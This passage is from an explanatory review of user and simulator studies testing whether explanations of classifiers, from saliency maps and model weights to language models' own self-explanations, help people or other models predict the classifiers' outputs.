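About a third of participants got the logistic regression's output wrong, even though they could see the full rule. On the changed input, their answers for the neural network were not significantly better than guessing. Some people spent more than half an hour calculating the network's output. Accuracy fell as the number of operations grew for decision trees, but the other two models showed no clear trend. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand the worksheets, so the figures partly measure skill with arithmetic and following instructions.

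These results show that a model may have to be very small for most people to use its full rule. The largest dataset had only five features. The researchers had planned to include one with ten but dropped it after pilot studies because the calculations took too long.

### Adding local explanations to global ones

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, compared global explanations alone with global and local explanations together. The 78 participants, who were machine learning researchers and practitioners, each saw 40 images and predicted whether a neural network trained on ImageNet would classify each one as "zebra". Everyone received basic information about the network, including its accuracy and some training images.

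The explanations used concepts such as "striped", "horse shape" or "savannah". The global version showed how much each concept contributed to the output "zebra" across many pictures of zebras. The local version showed how much each concept contributed to the output for the image the participant was judging.

| Explanation | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global | 28 | 65% |
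| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

Knowing which concepts were important did not help people predict individual outputs, and may have made their predictions slightly worse. Adding the local scores clearly improved their predictions. Some participants said they combined the two, for example by giving more weight to a local score if the concept was important globally.

The local scores partly reveal the network's output, which makes the improvement less impressive. They measure how much each concept contributes to the predicted probability of "zebra" for that image, so if all of them are close to zero, the output is probably not "zebra". For example, one image showed a cross between a donkey and a zebra. All its scores were zero, and the network's output was not "zebra". Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during their tests to prevent this kind of leak. A user would also have to run the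 network on the image to get these scores, and could then just read the output.

The benefit was also smallest on images that the network got wrong, where a person most needs help. On these 11 images, judged wrong by what most participants saw in them, accuracy was 68 per cent without explanations, 68 per cent with global ones and 74 per cent with both, and the differences were not significant. These breakdowns need some caution because the overall 69 per cent for the group without explanations is higher than the figure the paper gives for that group on any type of image.

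Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their test may be unfair to global explanations, because they asked participants only about single images, many of them borderline. This is a reasonable objection to using the test to judge global explanations in general. But one would expect the gap between global and local understanding to appear in single and borderline cases, and it did appear here among people who work with such models professionally.

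### Feeling that one understands

People may not notice gaps in their understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand something complicated until they have to explain it. Psychologists first found it with everyday objects and natural phenomena, such as bicycles and tides.

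Chromik and colleagues ran one supervised study with 40 participants and another with 107 online workers. The intended users were not technical experts. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan applications, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest (a model in which many decision trees vote). The applications appeared in a table, with each cell coloured by that feature's SHAP value for that applicant. Participants had to form their own picture of the whole model from these local explanations. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it.

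The researchers suggest two causes. People turn a few local explanations into general rules, and only notice the rules are inconsistent when they try to state them. They also see how a feature affected some applicants and assume they know how it affects all of them, although features in a random forest can interact.

The drop is in people's opinion of their own understanding, so it doesn't measure how well they could predict an output. But it is a reason to distrust studies that only ask participants whether an explanation helped. After two practice trials in the experiment by Kares and colleagues, about 96 per cent of participants agreed that they understood well how to use saliency maps to evaluate a classifier. They then misjudged more than a third of the images. They were also about equally satisfied with the maps from all three methods, although Grad-CAM led to better estimates.

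### Whether prediction is the right test

Researchers disagree about which of these tasks measures understanding. Sixt and colleagues prefer asking people to find the features that bias a model. They call forward simulation "very challenging" and cite the low accuracy in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study. A test can hardly show which explanation is better if almost everyone scores close to chance. Lay people can manage to find biases, and the answers still depend on how the model behaves. Developers also often need to find biases. Someone who discovers that a classifier relies on snow, for example, can collect better training photographs without predicting any outputs.

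Arora and colleagues also worry that people can't be expected to simulate a model after seeing a few examples, so they added the editing task.

Colin and colleagues hold that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output correctly. They argue that people already mean this when they call a linear classifier interpretable, since a user can form a mental model of it that gives an answer for any input. A prediction test also detects explanations that people find convincing but that don't match the classifier.

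Their own results weaken the claim that prediction is too difficult. People correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of outputs on the husky task with Grad-CAM, so low scores elsewhere may reflect what participants had failed to learn and not just a bad test. But prediction scores also depend on things other than understanding. A person can score well through belief projection, and participants in the study by Slack and colleagues could know the complete rule and still fail because of an arithmetic error.

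The two tests suit different purposes, but naming the right features doesn't show that someone can predict the outputs. A participant in the study by Sixt and colleagues could rate all five attributes correctly and still not know how the network would classify a blue animal whose legs are slightly further out than Peeky's, because the legs suggest Stretchy but the colour suggests Peeky. Since the researchers can generate any combination of attributes, they could show participants such animals after the ratings and ask them to predict the network's output.

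## Experiments on cases the classifier gets wrong

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people to predict a network's outputs, and people did far better on photographs the network classified correctly than on those it got wrong. Belief projection would produce this gap, and other researchers have tested for belief projection directly.

### Measuring belief projection

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) asked people to predict how "a robot" would classify photographs. The robot was a neural network trained on ImageNet. Each participant saw 150 photographs, 50 that the network had classified correctly and 100 that it had classified wrongly, and chose between two labels for each. One label was always the true one. The other was the network's wrong output or, if the network had been right, a class it often confused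 with the true one. Participants knew the robot sometimes made mistakes but got no feedback on their predictions. The analysis covers 631 people.

Someone who always knew the true label and expected the network to choose it would predict all of the correct outputs and none of the errors. The 76 people who saw no explanations predicted 85.3 per cent of the correct outputs but only 32.5 per cent of the errors, which is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

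The gap was wider for familiar classes. Seven other people had rated how confident they were that they could tell each pair of classes apart. Most people can distinguish a barn from a flagpole, but few can distinguish a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier. The higher the rating for a pair, the more often participants predicted the classifier's correct outputs and the less often they predicted its errors.

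Yang and colleagues didn't ask participants what they saw in each photograph. They assumed that people usually knew the true label, which is reasonable for barns but less so for terriers. Participants may also have believed that the robot was usually right, without expecting it to resemble them. Someone who believed this would still predict the robot's answer by deciding what the photograph showed, so their predictions would fail on the same cases.

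Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, found the same tendency in a preregistered experiment. The network had classified only 30 of the experiment's 89 photographs (34 per cent) correctly, but the 41 people who saw no explanations expected it to choose the true label in 73 per cent of trials.

### How maps and examples change predictions

In the 2021 experiment, another 66 people saw each photograph with a saliency map and four example images, two from each of the classes they had to choose between. The researchers used a second model to select examples likely to lead a viewer to the network's output.

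| Correct predictions | No explanation | Maps and selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| In the experiment, with two errors for every correct output | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| If the network were wrong 10% of the time (calculated) | 80.0% | 75.4% |

The explanations improved the overall score because the sample contained so many errors. The last row applies the same success rates to a more accurate classifier, where the explanations lower the score. At these rates, they would raise it only if the network were wrong on more than about 36 per cent of inputs. The calculation assumes that people would predict each kind of output just as well in a sample with fewer errors, which nobody tested.

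An overall score also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 photographs, of which the network has misclassified 100. With the explanations, the inspector would predict 44 of the errors instead of 33, but would also wrongly expect an error on 190 correctly classified photographs instead of 133. This tradeoff might be worthwhile in a safety check, but not if every suspected error leads to an expensive investigation.

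Participants may have improved on errors partly because they became more suspicious in general. The explanations made them choose the false label about 11 percentage points more often when the network was wrong, but also about 6 points more often when it was right. Only the difference of about 5 points suggests that they became better at telling the two situations apart.

Across all the groups, maps improved participants' predictions when the network was wrong and worsened them when it was right. In one photograph of a barn, the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building, a clue that the network had chosen "flagpole". Selected examples improved predictions of correct outputs compared with random examples, but had no significant effect on predictions of errors. The examples may have taught participants more about the subjects of the pictures than about the network. Pictures of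 two kinds of terrier, for instance, can teach a person to recognise the breeds, but this helps them predict the network's output only when the network recognises the breeds too.

The researchers computed both kinds of explanation using the output that participants had to predict, so the explanations could partly reveal that output, as in the zebra experiment by Schrouff and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues used their 2022 experiment to test a mathematical account of how people interpret a saliency map. In this account, a person starts with their own expectation about the output, then asks which label the map would best justify. If *x* is the photograph, *e* the map and *c* a possible label, Bayes' rule gives

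P(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ P(*e* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*).

The last term is the expectation without a map, which the researchers took from the group that saw no explanations. To estimate the middle term, they asked other participants to draw around the parts of each photograph that mattered for a given label. The likelihood of the network's map given a label fell exponentially as the map's resemblance to the average drawing for that label decreased.

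Suppose a person gives the network a 70 per cent chance of choosing the true label and a 30 per cent chance of choosing the false one. If the map is three times as likely under the false label, the odds change from 70:30 to 70:90, and the person now gives the false label a 56 per cent chance.

The account's predictions for the 89 photographs had a correlation of 0.86 with the average answers of 46 people who saw maps. Part of this correlation comes from the starting expectations, but the account predicted the answers significantly better than those expectations alone. It also fits the failure of maps on the foxes in the study by Colin and colleagues, because it predicts that a map leaves a person's starting expectation unchanged if they would draw around the same parts for both labels.

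In this experiment, maps increased correct predictions by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and reduced them by about 3 points when it was right. The effect varied a lot between photographs, and on 33 of the 89, people who saw the map predicted the output less well than people who didn't.

### Guessing the wrong label

Knowing that a classifier is wrong does not tell a person which wrong label it chose. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) asked 150 online workers to identify the wrong labels that an ImageNet classifier had given to photographs. The workers saw each photograph with its true label and were told that the computer had made a mistake. They then chose from five options, of which one was the classifier's output and the other four were random ImageNet classes.

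Some workers also saw five saliency maps made with three methods. In the first experiment, workers with maps chose the right option 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for workers without them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. Maps again reduced accuracy, from 73 to 63 per cent.

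The researchers had sorted the errors by their probable cause:

| Probable cause, second experiment | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The background suggests another class | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| Part of the object looks like another class | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The photograph contains another object | 20 | 71% | 74% |
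| The "true" label may be wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were significant. The result for backgrounds is surprising, because a map should help most when a classifier relies on something other than the object. In one case, the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain. Eighteen photographs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the first experiment also found a significant drop for errors of this kind.

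The workers could do well without understanding the classifier, because the random options made guessing easy. If a photograph shows a husky and the options are wolf, toaster, violin, lighthouse and teapot, most people will choose wolf. This left less room for the maps to improve their guesses. Showing five maps together may also have confused people, and Shen and Huang acknowledge that they can't tell whether one good map would have worked better.

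The contrast with the experiments by Yang and colleagues is partly due to the task. With only two options, a person who rejects the true label has predicted the error, so a map only has to make them suspect a mistake. Shen and Huang's workers didn't need that warning, but they did need to know what the classifier had mistaken the object for, which a highlighted region may not reveal.

### When saliency maps help

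*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people who saw maps with people who saw no explanation. Maps improved at least one measure of performance in 26 of the 47, made no difference to at least one in 33, and worsened at least one in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can have several results. They don't reflect how large the effects were or how many measures in a study were affected.

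Maps usually helped people answer questions about the classifier only if its output was wrong. When people had to classify the image themselves with the classifier's help, maps usually helped only if its output was right. A map that highlights something irrelevant can expose an error to someone looking for one. But someone trying to identify the image may take a plausible map as a reason to accept a wrong output, and Müller cites several studies in which this happened. The abstract of the published version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), states more cautiously that the classifier's accuracy strongly affected the results.

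The most consistent benefits came from studies where people looked for biases or faults in a classifier. No study found a consistent benefit when the task was to predict the classifier's output. Müller warns that tasks with similar instructions can require different kinds of knowledge. Colin and colleagues gave people the same prediction task with three sets of images, but people had to detect a bias for the huskies, learn a successful strategy for the leaves, and understand why the network confused two species for the foxes.

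We can learn little from these results about how often maps would help in ordinary work. Nearly a quarter of the studies altered the model or the data to create biases, and more than two thirds used images that most people can easily classify. Only about half reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed.

### Learning from a classifier's answers

People can also learn about a classifier by predicting its outputs and then seeing what it did. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared this kind of practice with explanations. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture. The model in this study was a classifier with 1,000 classes, one for each possible answer.

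Each of the 280 participants worked with one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What color is the umbrella?", and 100 pictures. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For the first 50 pictures, some participants got feedback after each prediction. All participants then took a test on the other 50 pictures, without feedback.

| | Will the answer be right? | What will the answer be? |
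|---|---|---|
| Simple guess | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback on 50 pictures | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The simple guess was "right" in the first task and the model's most common answer to that question in the second. Without feedback, participants barely beat the simple guess in one task and did worse in the other. With feedback, they clearly beat it in both.

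Participants learned that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed. For "What time is it?", they learned to expect "daytime" instead of a clock time. People can use this kind of global knowledge directly to predict an output. Participants couldn't have learned the model's usual answer from a list of the most important words in the question.

The researchers also tested three kinds of explanation. One showed the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, but not the answers themselves. The others used maps, including Grad-CAM maps, to show which parts of the picture or question affected the answer. None significantly improved predictions, with or without feedback.

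The maps contained some information about failures. A small neural network trained on features of the question and picture predicted with 65 per cent accuracy whether the model would fail. When Grad-CAM maps replaced the picture features, accuracy rose to 73 per cent. But the network learned from tens of thousands of examples, while participants had only 50. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

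*It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), a longer version of the study, mentions two informal tests of experts. Without feedback, a researcher in visual question answering predicted failures with 80 per cent accuracy, and a researcher in another area of computer vision with 60 per cent. Two people are too few to establish a general difference, but the result fits the idea that experience with this kind of model matters.

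The study didn't need to add extra errors to its failure task, because the model was wrong on about 42 per cent of an ordinary sample of pictures. The answer-prediction task paired questions with random pictures. In earlier work, about 79 per cent of such pairs made no sense, such as a question about an umbrella when the picture had none. These questions have no correct answer, so people can't predict the model's answer by working out the right one. This makes the task a good test of what people learned about the model, but people would rarely ask such questions in practice.

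Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, used the classifier's mistakes as teaching material. Their neural network sorted Boston housing into low, medium and high prices. All 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science; 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. The researchers replaced feature names with codes because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanations.

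Participants first studied one explained example from each price class. They then predicted the network's output for two homes that it had misclassified. Only 35 of the 92 predictions (38 per cent) were right, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three classes. The researchers then showed them explanations of other misclassified homes and of counterfactual examples, and repeated the questions. This time 54 of the 92 (59 per cent) were right.

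The improvement may come partly from practice, because participants answered the same questions about the same two homes. The experiment also had no comparison group that studied additional correctly classified homes instead. So it can't show that the mistakes themselves caused the improvement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested people on new pictures, which gives better evidence that people can learn from a classifier's answers, but they didn't separate the effect of seeing errors from that of seeing correct answers.

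Jalali and colleagues also asked participants how each feature affected the output for two correctly classified homes, one well inside the low-price class and one closer to the decision boundary. Participants with SHAP scored an average of 8.18 for the first home and 5.55 for the second. With LIME, the averages were 5.42 and 6.0, which is not a significant difference. Since the researchers used only one home of each kind, something else about the homes may have caused the drop with SHAP.

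The researchers asked 20 participants which home was harder, and 15 named the one far from the boundary. None of these 15 had answered all the questions about the other home correctly. About three quarters of all participants also said the explanations of the first examples weren't enough to work out what the network would do with a new home.

### Knowing a model's weights and missing its mistakes

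People can be good at predicting a model's outputs and still be bad at noticing when those outputs are wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports this result from experiments with a model that estimated the prices of New York flats. The model output a price instead of a class, so it had no decision boundary, and its mistakes could be small or large.

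The model predicted a flat's price as a weighted sum of its features. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the features and the predicted price. For each flat, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the actual sale price themselves. The two versions gave the same rounded prices for almost all the flats, so the groups differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

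In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its prices better than the other groups who were given a model. But seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's price for an unusual flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the second and third added $700,000, although people in a one-bedroom flat have little use for them. People who saw the weights kept their own estimates closer to this inflated price than people who did not.

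The researchers invented the flat, so it had no sale price. They treated the model's price as too high because the model ignores how the number of bathrooms compares with the number of bedrooms. In a second experiment with 750 people, the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical American home prices and got similar results.

The two findings are compatible because the weights show how the model calculates a price, not what buyers would pay. A participant can add the value of three bathrooms correctly without noticing that the flat is strange. To notice the model's mistake, they have to compare the price with what they know about housing.

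This explains why seeing the weights might not help, but not why it would do harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat, and suspect that people's guesses about the model also influenced their own estimates of the price. Participants who couldn't see the weights underestimated the model's price for the unusual flat, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for its odd layout. This belief projection made their predictions of the model worse, but it may have kept their own estimates closer to a sensible price.

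Two more experiments tested these explanations. In one, 999 people estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its prices. Seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the unusual prices. In the other, 800 people did not guess the model's price, so such a guess could not influence their estimates. Seeing the weights still made them worse at correcting the model, but made no significant difference when a message warned them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the idea that the numbers were a distraction, although in practice a person or program would first have to recognise which flats were unusual.

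Too much detail can also make a model harder to predict. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights could have calculated the model's price exactly, but on average they predicted it less accurately than the other groups did. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data. The result is consistent with the study by Slack and colleagues, in which people had difficulty with complete worksheets.

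### Reading too much into an explanation

People sometimes draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this with 200 people online in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They explained logistic regressions and decision trees in four ways: displaying the model itself, drawing the regions it assigned to each class, giving a counterfactual, and listing feature importances. For each explanation, participants judged one statement it supported and one it left open.

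Participants were better at recognising which conclusions an explanation supported than which it left open. They understood feature importances and pictures of the regions best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from these most often. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

For example, if the woman in the loan example learned that the strict rule would approve her once she paid off her debts, she might wrongly conclude from this counterfactual that debt matters most to the classifier on average.

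Chromik and colleagues found that people draw general conclusions from explanations of single cases. Xuan and colleagues also found the reverse, with people drawing conclusions about single cases from global explanations. Their participants judged statements instead of predicting outputs, so the study doesn't show how many wrong predictions these conclusions would cause. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits or adding another explanation that covers what is missing. A lender that publishes a ranking of features could add that the ranking doesn't determine the decision when an applicant's features point to different outcomes.

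## Tests with language models

A language model that answers yes/no questions works as a classifier with two classes, and it can also give reasons for its answers. Researchers have tested whether these self-explanations help someone predict the other answers of the model, called the target. In many of the tests, a second language model, called the simulator, makes the predictions in place of a person.

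### Predicting a model from its own explanations

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual simulation (predicting the output for a changed input) to test the explanations that language models write for their own answers. They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who compared the truth with the classifier's output. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

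In the test, the target first answers a question and explains its answer. A language model then writes several related questions that a reader might be able to answer from the explanation. People judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each new question, and the researchers discard the questions where it doesn't. Finally, the target answers the remaining questions. Precision is the share of these answers that match what people inferred. A second measure, generality, is higher when the remaining questions differ more from each other, since an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question reveals little.

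The models tested were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task used general-knowledge questions that require several steps of reasoning, and the other asked which of two replies to a post people would prefer. Precision was about 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially more precise than those written after it. Precision also did not correlate with how factually correct and coherent people found an explanation, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make it more predictable.

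Chen, Zhong and colleagues checked their measure on questions that the target model had answered correctly, by making the model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so the measure detects some bad explanations. But these explanations were also arguments for false answers. A reader who believed them would expect the model to give false answers, when it might still give true ones.

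The 80 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because nobody predicted the answers without seeing the explanations. People were told to use their own knowledge wherever the explanation left something out, so belief projection may account for part of the figure.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* mentions an extension by Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) to tasks in which the target writes free text instead of choosing an answer. They found that explanations helped more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge.

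### Gains over a baseline without explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added the missing baseline. The researchers tested 18 targets, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In most of the datasets, the target read a short description of a person and answered a yes/no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The two cases in each pair were entries from the same dataset that differed in at most two features.

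Five simulators predicted the target's answer to the second case. They always saw the first case and the target's answer to it, and they made one prediction with the target's explanation and one without. The researchers report the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent, removing about 35 per cent of their errors. Across the 18 targets, the gain in accuracy ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the share of errors removed ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

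There is clear evidence that self-explanations help simulators predict a model's answers to similar cases, but much of the help doesn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. In all five families, explanations by other models provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference was statistically reliable, and the researchers take it as evidence that a model has some knowledge of itself that other models lack.

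Explanations also reduced the simulators' bias towards predicting a change. When the target gave the same answer to both cases, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without explanations and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with them. Part of the gain may therefore come from making a simulator more likely to repeat the first answer, which another model's explanation could also do. But Mayne and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with other baselines.

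The average also includes explanations that mislead. After reading the explanation, all five simulators were wrong on 5 to 15 per cent of predictions, depending on the target. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that its principle is not to intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The dataset of such dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain, 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a dataset about diabetes. Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized target, gave explanations of its moral choices that made the predictions worse.

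Knowing which features matter did not generally show where explanations would mislead. In the breast cancer dataset, the degree of malignancy had the largest effect on the targets' answers. But changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made misleading explanations more common, while changing the degree of malignancy did not.

A language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so some of its answers are unpredictable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests should allow for this. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by running two of their targets repeatedly. A simulator that always chose the target's most common answer would have had a normalised gain of 78 per cent for one target and 91 per cent for the other. The actual gains were about 35 per cent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. *From Plausible to Actionable*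 also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. If so, a test that asks for explanations would describe a slightly different system from the one people use without them.

### Whether self-explanations help people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as simulators. The 28 participants were students, most of whom used language models often. In each trial, they saw a general-knowledge question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

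Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 700 predictions in each condition, this is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Like the lenders in the study by Chromik and colleagues, participants seem to have felt that they understood more than they did.

Accuracy depended more on the type of follow-up question than on whether people saw an explanation. People were right 82 per cent of the time, even without an explanation, when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some". When it introduced a new condition, they were right 36 per cent of the time without explanations and 40 per cent with them, both worse than guessing. One such question was whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. An explanation of the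 original answer may not cover the new condition.

Participants' written comments show when explanations helped. Some participants found a criterion in the explanation and applied it to the new question. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the target's next answer.

Hong and Roth found much larger gains with simulators, averaging about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1 over three targets. But the simulators could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while people always had to choose. In one condition, GPT-3.5's score rose from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent when it was given GPT-4's explanations, mostly because it guessed more often. It guessed on 57 per cent of the questions without the explanations and 91 per cent with them. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent.

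The researchers also measured how often a simulator repeated the target's original answer. Explanations reduced this repetition most when the original answer was wrong. In these cases, with GPT-4 as the target and follow-ups written by language models, it fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. Hong and Roth treat this as a helpful correction, but a target that was wrong about one question may also be wrong about a similar one, and a simulator that switches to the true answer would then predict the target less well.

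### Important words and written reasons

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same two researchers compared self-explanations with feature importances. Three small language models answered questions about a passage of text, either with a phrase from the passage or by saying that it contained no answer. An attribution method measured how much each sentence and word of the passage affected the answer, and a template turned the result into a statement such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'." GPT-5 mini, the simulator, then predicted the small model's answer to another question about the same passage.

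The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the simulator's prediction exactly matched the target's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Importances rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
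| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Knowing the importance of single words was almost useless for predicting the target's answers. For a question about who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, the most important word was "Arthur", which doesn't help the simulator predict how the target will answer another question, such as what the engine was for. A whole sentence at least shows what the word was connected to, and a rationale can also describe how the target got from the evidence to the answer.

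However, the simulator may have learned about the passage rather than the target. The prompts in the paper gave it the questions and the target's first answer but not the passage, so any explanation that quoted or summarised the passage could help it answer the second question. In one case, the simulator had invented a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The target's reasoning included the fact that the passage contained no such office, and the simulator then correctly predicted that the target would give no answer.

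Two controls measure parts of this effect. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence improved predictions by 4.5 points, while the sentence the attribution method ranked most important improved them by 16.9. So the method selected useful sentences, although a sentence can be useful because it contains facts that any model would need. The other control used one target's step-by-step reasoning to predict a different target's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters as much.

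The gains also depended on the simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers, the most important sentence added only 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. On general-knowledge questions, however, where there was no hidden passage to quote, neither Chen, Zhong and colleagues nor Hong and Roth found a clear advantage for reasoning before the answer.

### Language models in place of people

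Simulators are much cheaper than participants, but they are useful substitutes only if they respond to explanations as people do. Chen, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of what an explanation implied with people's, scoring agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On the general-knowledge questions, people's agreement was 0.50 with each other and 0.49 with GPT-4. On the choice between two replies, it was only 0.27 with each other and 0.30 with GPT-4. GPT-4 matched a person's judgements about as well as another person did, but people often disagreed about what an explanation implied.

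Agreement was low on the separate task of predicting the target's answer. In Hong and Roth's study, the simulator and the participants made the same yes/no prediction about 60 per cent of the time, with or without explanations. The large gains for simulators in that study are therefore weak evidence that the same explanations would help people.

### Concepts from inside a classifier

Researchers have also used simulators to test explanations based on a classifier's internal features. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues tested explanations of neural networks that classify texts, for example by the writer's emotion or the profession of the person described. An algorithm divides the network's internal activity into recurring patterns, called concepts. It labels each concept with the words that activate it most, then calculates how much the concept contributes to each class.

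The simulator studies 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and the concepts, then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without any explanation. The classifier is wrong about half of the texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that some methods of finding concepts led to better predictions than giving no explanation, while others led to worse ones. The methods that helped included sparse autoencoders, which represent the internal activity with a small number of active features at a time.

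In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and a different group of colleagues repeated the test with new classifiers and simulators, and added word importances and written rationales. Concepts and word importances produced statistically significant gains with their main simulator, Qwen 3.5 9B, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. Two of the other three simulators showed similar small gains, but the third, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the reverse pattern.

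The researchers suspect that simulators mostly classify the texts themselves, which is a form of belief projection. In one condition, the simulator was given only the task and the class names, with no classifier outputs or explanations, yet it predicted more than 70 per cent of the classifier's outputs correctly on several datasets. Always choosing the true class would have given 50 per cent, so the simulator must have shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. On a dataset of film reviews, simulators chose the true class almost every time, whatever explanation they had received.

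The content of the concepts sometimes made no difference to the simulator's score. To explain the class "dentist", one method gave the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified" as evidence for it, while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it. The simulator averaged 71.2 per cent with either method when it had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own opinion predicted the classifier's output less well.

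*ConSim* had tried to prevent simulators from solving the task directly by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". A simulator can't recognise a surgeon as "Class 1" until it has worked out what the label means. But an explanation can reveal the meaning without revealing anything about how the classifier decides. To demonstrate this, the researchers made an explanation that gave only the name of each class as its concept, so that "surgeon" explained the label for surgeons. It beat every real concept method, because it let the simulator go back to classifying the texts itself.

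*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends using this empty explanation as a baseline whenever the names are hidden. Researchers should also include many of the classifier's errors, compare several simulators, repeat the test often enough to get stable results, and choose unfamiliar or difficult tasks. These controls make it easier to notice when a simulator is ignoring an explanation.

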